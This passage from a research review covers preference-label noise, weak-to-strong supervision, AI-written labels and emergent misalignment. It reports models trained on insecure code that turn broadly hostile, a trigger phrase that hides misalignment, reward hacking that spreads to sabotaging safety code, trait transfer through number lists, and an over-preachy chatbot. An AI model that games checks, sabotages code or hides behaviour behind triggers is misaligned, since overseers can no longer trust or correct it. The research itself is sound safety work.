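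Gao and colleagues also concentrated errors on pairs of similar quality, and simulated an unreliable scorer. At the same error rate, all three kinds did about the same harm. But none of them consistently favoured replies with a particular feature, as the errors of a labeller who prefers confident prose would.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested such a bias by flipping labels according to length, so that shorter replies tended to win. Dr.DPO, an existing training method designed to withstand wrong labels, did worse than the ordinary method it was meant to improve on once 20% or more of the labels were flipped this way. The paper's own method, GAPO, gives less weight to comparisons whose result would change most if the model's settings shifted slightly. Its performance declined more gradually.

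GAPO's advantage is smaller than that comparison suggests. In a separate experiment, randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowered the score of SimPO, a standard method, from 32.1 to 25.1 on a test of how well models follow instructions. GAPO started higher but fell slightly more, from 35.7 to 27.8. It also identified bad labels only roughly. Of the fifth of comparisons it weighted least, only 30.1% had flipped labels.

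Another approach changes the penalty. Under the usual formula, a comparison that strongly contradicts the reward model gets a very large penalty, and therefore a strong influence on training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, limit it. If d is the score of the labelled winner minus that of the loser, and a is the assumed ratio of wrong labels to right ones, the new penalty is

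−log((exp(d) + a) / (exp(d) + 1))

When 20% of the labels are wrong, a is 0.25 and the new penalty never exceeds 1.39. The usual penalty is about 5 when the labelled winner scores 5 points lower than the loser, and it keeps growing with the gap. Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on several datasets, and they prove that overestimating the share of wrong labels does no harm in the ideal case.

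Their analysis assumes that every comparison has one right answer. A question on which people honestly split 73 to 27 would look the same as a unanimous one with 27% of its labels flipped. The method would push the two scores as far apart as possible and treat the minority's answers as noise.

*RLTHF* (2025) went further and reversed every human label that a model disputed, which was 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20% in a set of summary comparisons. Systems trained on the reversed labels had a higher average win rate than those trained on the originals. This suggests that many of the disputed labels were careless, but the average doesn't show how many came from people with unusual needs.

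### Narrow training with broad effects

All these experiments train and test a system on the same kind of task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues instead trained GPT-4o on programming and then asked it about other subjects. The training data was about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw the reply didn't mention. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the retrained model's answers were hostile or harmful, such as a claim that AI should rule over people, while the original model gave practically no such answers. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, about 6% of the retrained model's answers were hostile or harmful.

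Several comparisons narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code had no such effect. Training on the same flawed code mostly had no such effect either when the user had asked for insecure code to teach a computer security class, which gave an innocent reason for the insecure answers. Models trained to comply with harmful requests refused less often than the models trained on insecure code, but showed much less of the general hostility.

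In another experiment, the training data contained flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The trained model gave hostile answers when it saw the phrase but otherwise seemed normal, so a developer who didn't know the phrase would have judged it safe.

Later work found the same effect with other kinds of bad answer. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) trained models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) mixed correct and incorrect advice in varying proportions. Broad misalignment began to appear when between 25% and 75% of the examples were incorrect, depending on the subject. An occasional careless label is therefore unlikely to cause it, but a contractor or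 faulty grader that supplies most of the answers on one subject might. A few hundred good examples were enough to reverse the misalignment.

OpenAI's researchers also found a feature inside the models that was active on text about morally dubious characters and became stronger after training on the bad answers. Strengthening it artificially made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, the model already had a general concept of a harmful speaker, and the bad answers made it act more like one.

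The bad answers fit "give bad medical advice" as well as they fit "be harmful", so something other than the labels must favour the broader lesson. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained a model to give bad advice on only one subject, but they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on others. Without the penalty, the model learned to be harmful in general, a solution that fitted the examples with a smaller change to the model and was more stable. These results identify the inductive bias but don't fully explain it, and researchers still can't predict which narrow data sets will have broad effects.

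Defective graders can produce a similar result. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave a model documents describing ways to fool automatic checks, then trained it on programming tasks where those tricks worked. When the model began to cheat, its behaviour on unrelated safety tests also got worse. Asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. As with the computer security class, the context of the answers also mattered. Instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the spread to other bad behaviour, although the model went on cheating.

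### Weak supervisors and strong students

If people can't judge the work of a more capable system, their labels will contain many mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, simulated this at OpenAI by letting a small language model label examples for a much larger one. They measured the share of the gap that the student recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

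The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half the gap.

On standard language tasks, a GPT-4-level student trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. It could recover nearly 80% when the researchers added a term that rewarded confident answers, even where these contradicted the labels. The large model probably had the relevant concepts already, and the labels mainly had to indicate which one to use. This is evidence for Barnett's and Christiano's expectation that capable models would need less teaching than Soares feared.

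The results were much worse for reward models, the task closest to learning values, where simple training recovered only about a tenth of the gap. The students could also learn to copy their supervisor's mistakes, particularly if they were trained for too long. Burns and colleagues warn that human mistakes may be easier to copy than a small model's, because language models learn from text that is full of human mistakes.

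*Automated Alignment Researchers* describes how, in 2026, Anthropic set copies of its model Claude to work on the same problem. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap between two small models after a week, and the copies of Claude recovered 97%. The best method the copies found transferred well to mathematics and less well to programming. When Anthropic used it to train a full-sized model, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Recovering most of the gap between one pair of models is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another pair.

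### Labels chosen to fit together

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a model without a supervisor. The method starts with a few random labels and searches for a complete set in which the model can predict each label from all the others and no labels contradict one another. For example, the set can't rank A above B and also B above A. The researchers then train the model on this set.

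This method matched training on correct labels in tests of truthfulness and of checking mathematical solutions. It did better than training on crowd workers' labels in comparisons of chatbot replies. A reward model trained this way for a version of Claude scored 75.0% on a standard test, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels.

Labels can be consistent and still not label the intended thing. The researchers invented a user who preferred poems that mention the sun, and the method did no better than chance at finding this preference. Many other ways of sorting poems are equally consistent, so the model had no basis for picking this one. A person's unusual wishes are hard to find for the same reason.

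Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier tests were too easy because truth was the most prominent difference between the examples, right and wrong answers were equally common, and every question had a definite answer. They built data sets without these advantages, and none of the methods they tried did reliably well. Combining methods helped only partly. The two reporters in the SmartVault present a similar problem, because labels can be perfectly consistent whether they follow "what is true" or "what this kind of person would call true".

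### Labels written from principles

Developers can also write down what they want and let a model apply it. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model a short list of principles, had it criticise and rewrite its own replies using them, and trained it on the revisions. The model then compared pairs of replies and chose the one that better followed a principle. These choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, but people still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

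People judged the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities, and it evaded fewer questions. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found little difference between model and human labels when training systems to write summaries. People preferred the summaries from the system trained on a model's labels to the starting model's summaries 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the system trained on human labels.

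Gao and colleagues collected error rates from several such projects. On one test of chatbot replies, between 15% and 34% of the models' labels disagreed with the reference answers, compared with 19% to 37% of people's. Even when the rates are similar, the errors can differ, because one model that labels everything can make the same mistake each time.

When Bai and colleagues trained their chatbot too much on such labels, it became preachy and added stock reassurances to its replies. The developer also still has to make the central choice of which principles to write, and a model then determines what counts as "harmful" in each case.

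Training data generated by a model can pass on traits that are not visible in the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second copy of the same original model, trained only on those numbers, then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often. Hostile tendencies passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations. The effect generally disappeared when the two models did not start from the same original model. Checking every number would have revealed nothing wrong, so developers who train on a model's output also need to examine the model that produced it.

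### Human-like similarity and fewer labels

How widely a learner generalizes from a label depends on which cases it treats as similar. If a household robot is penalized for stealing sweets, its owner will want it to avoid other kinds of theft too, without a separate penalty for each. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested whether a learner generalizes better in this way when it judges similarity much as a person does.

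The researchers took 50 short descriptions of actions from the ETHICS collection. People rated each action from 0 to 100 for morality and for other values, such as honesty and fairness, and judged how similar the actions were. The researchers then obtained similarity judgements from 20 language models. For each model, they built a simple learning program that used those similarities to predict ratings. The program chose among 25 of the actions, with the human rating as its reward, and then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

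Programs whose similarities were closer to people's chose better actions in both phases, and took fewer immoral ones while learning. This held for all ten qualities that people had rated except how difficult an action would be, where human-like similarity gave no significant advantage on new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty varies too much from person to person. As a check, they had the programs learn the number of characters in each description, and human-like similarity didn't work best for that task.

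A model with more human-like similarities may also be better in other ways, so the comparison between language models can't show what caused the improvement. A simulation that scrambled the similarities by controlled amounts gives stronger evidence. Performance fell as the scrambling increased, and beyond a certain point the program would have done better with no similarity information.

The programs needed few distinct examples, but they could receive feedback up to 1,000 times, which is more than most users would give. Each rating was the average of ratings from about 20 English-speaking internet users in the United States, and all 50 actions came from the part of ETHICS that deals with justice. Good similarities helped the program extend this group's average opinion to new cases of the same kind. A user who disagreed with the group would need a program that also learned where her sense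 of similarity differs from theirs, which Wynn and colleagues leave to future work.
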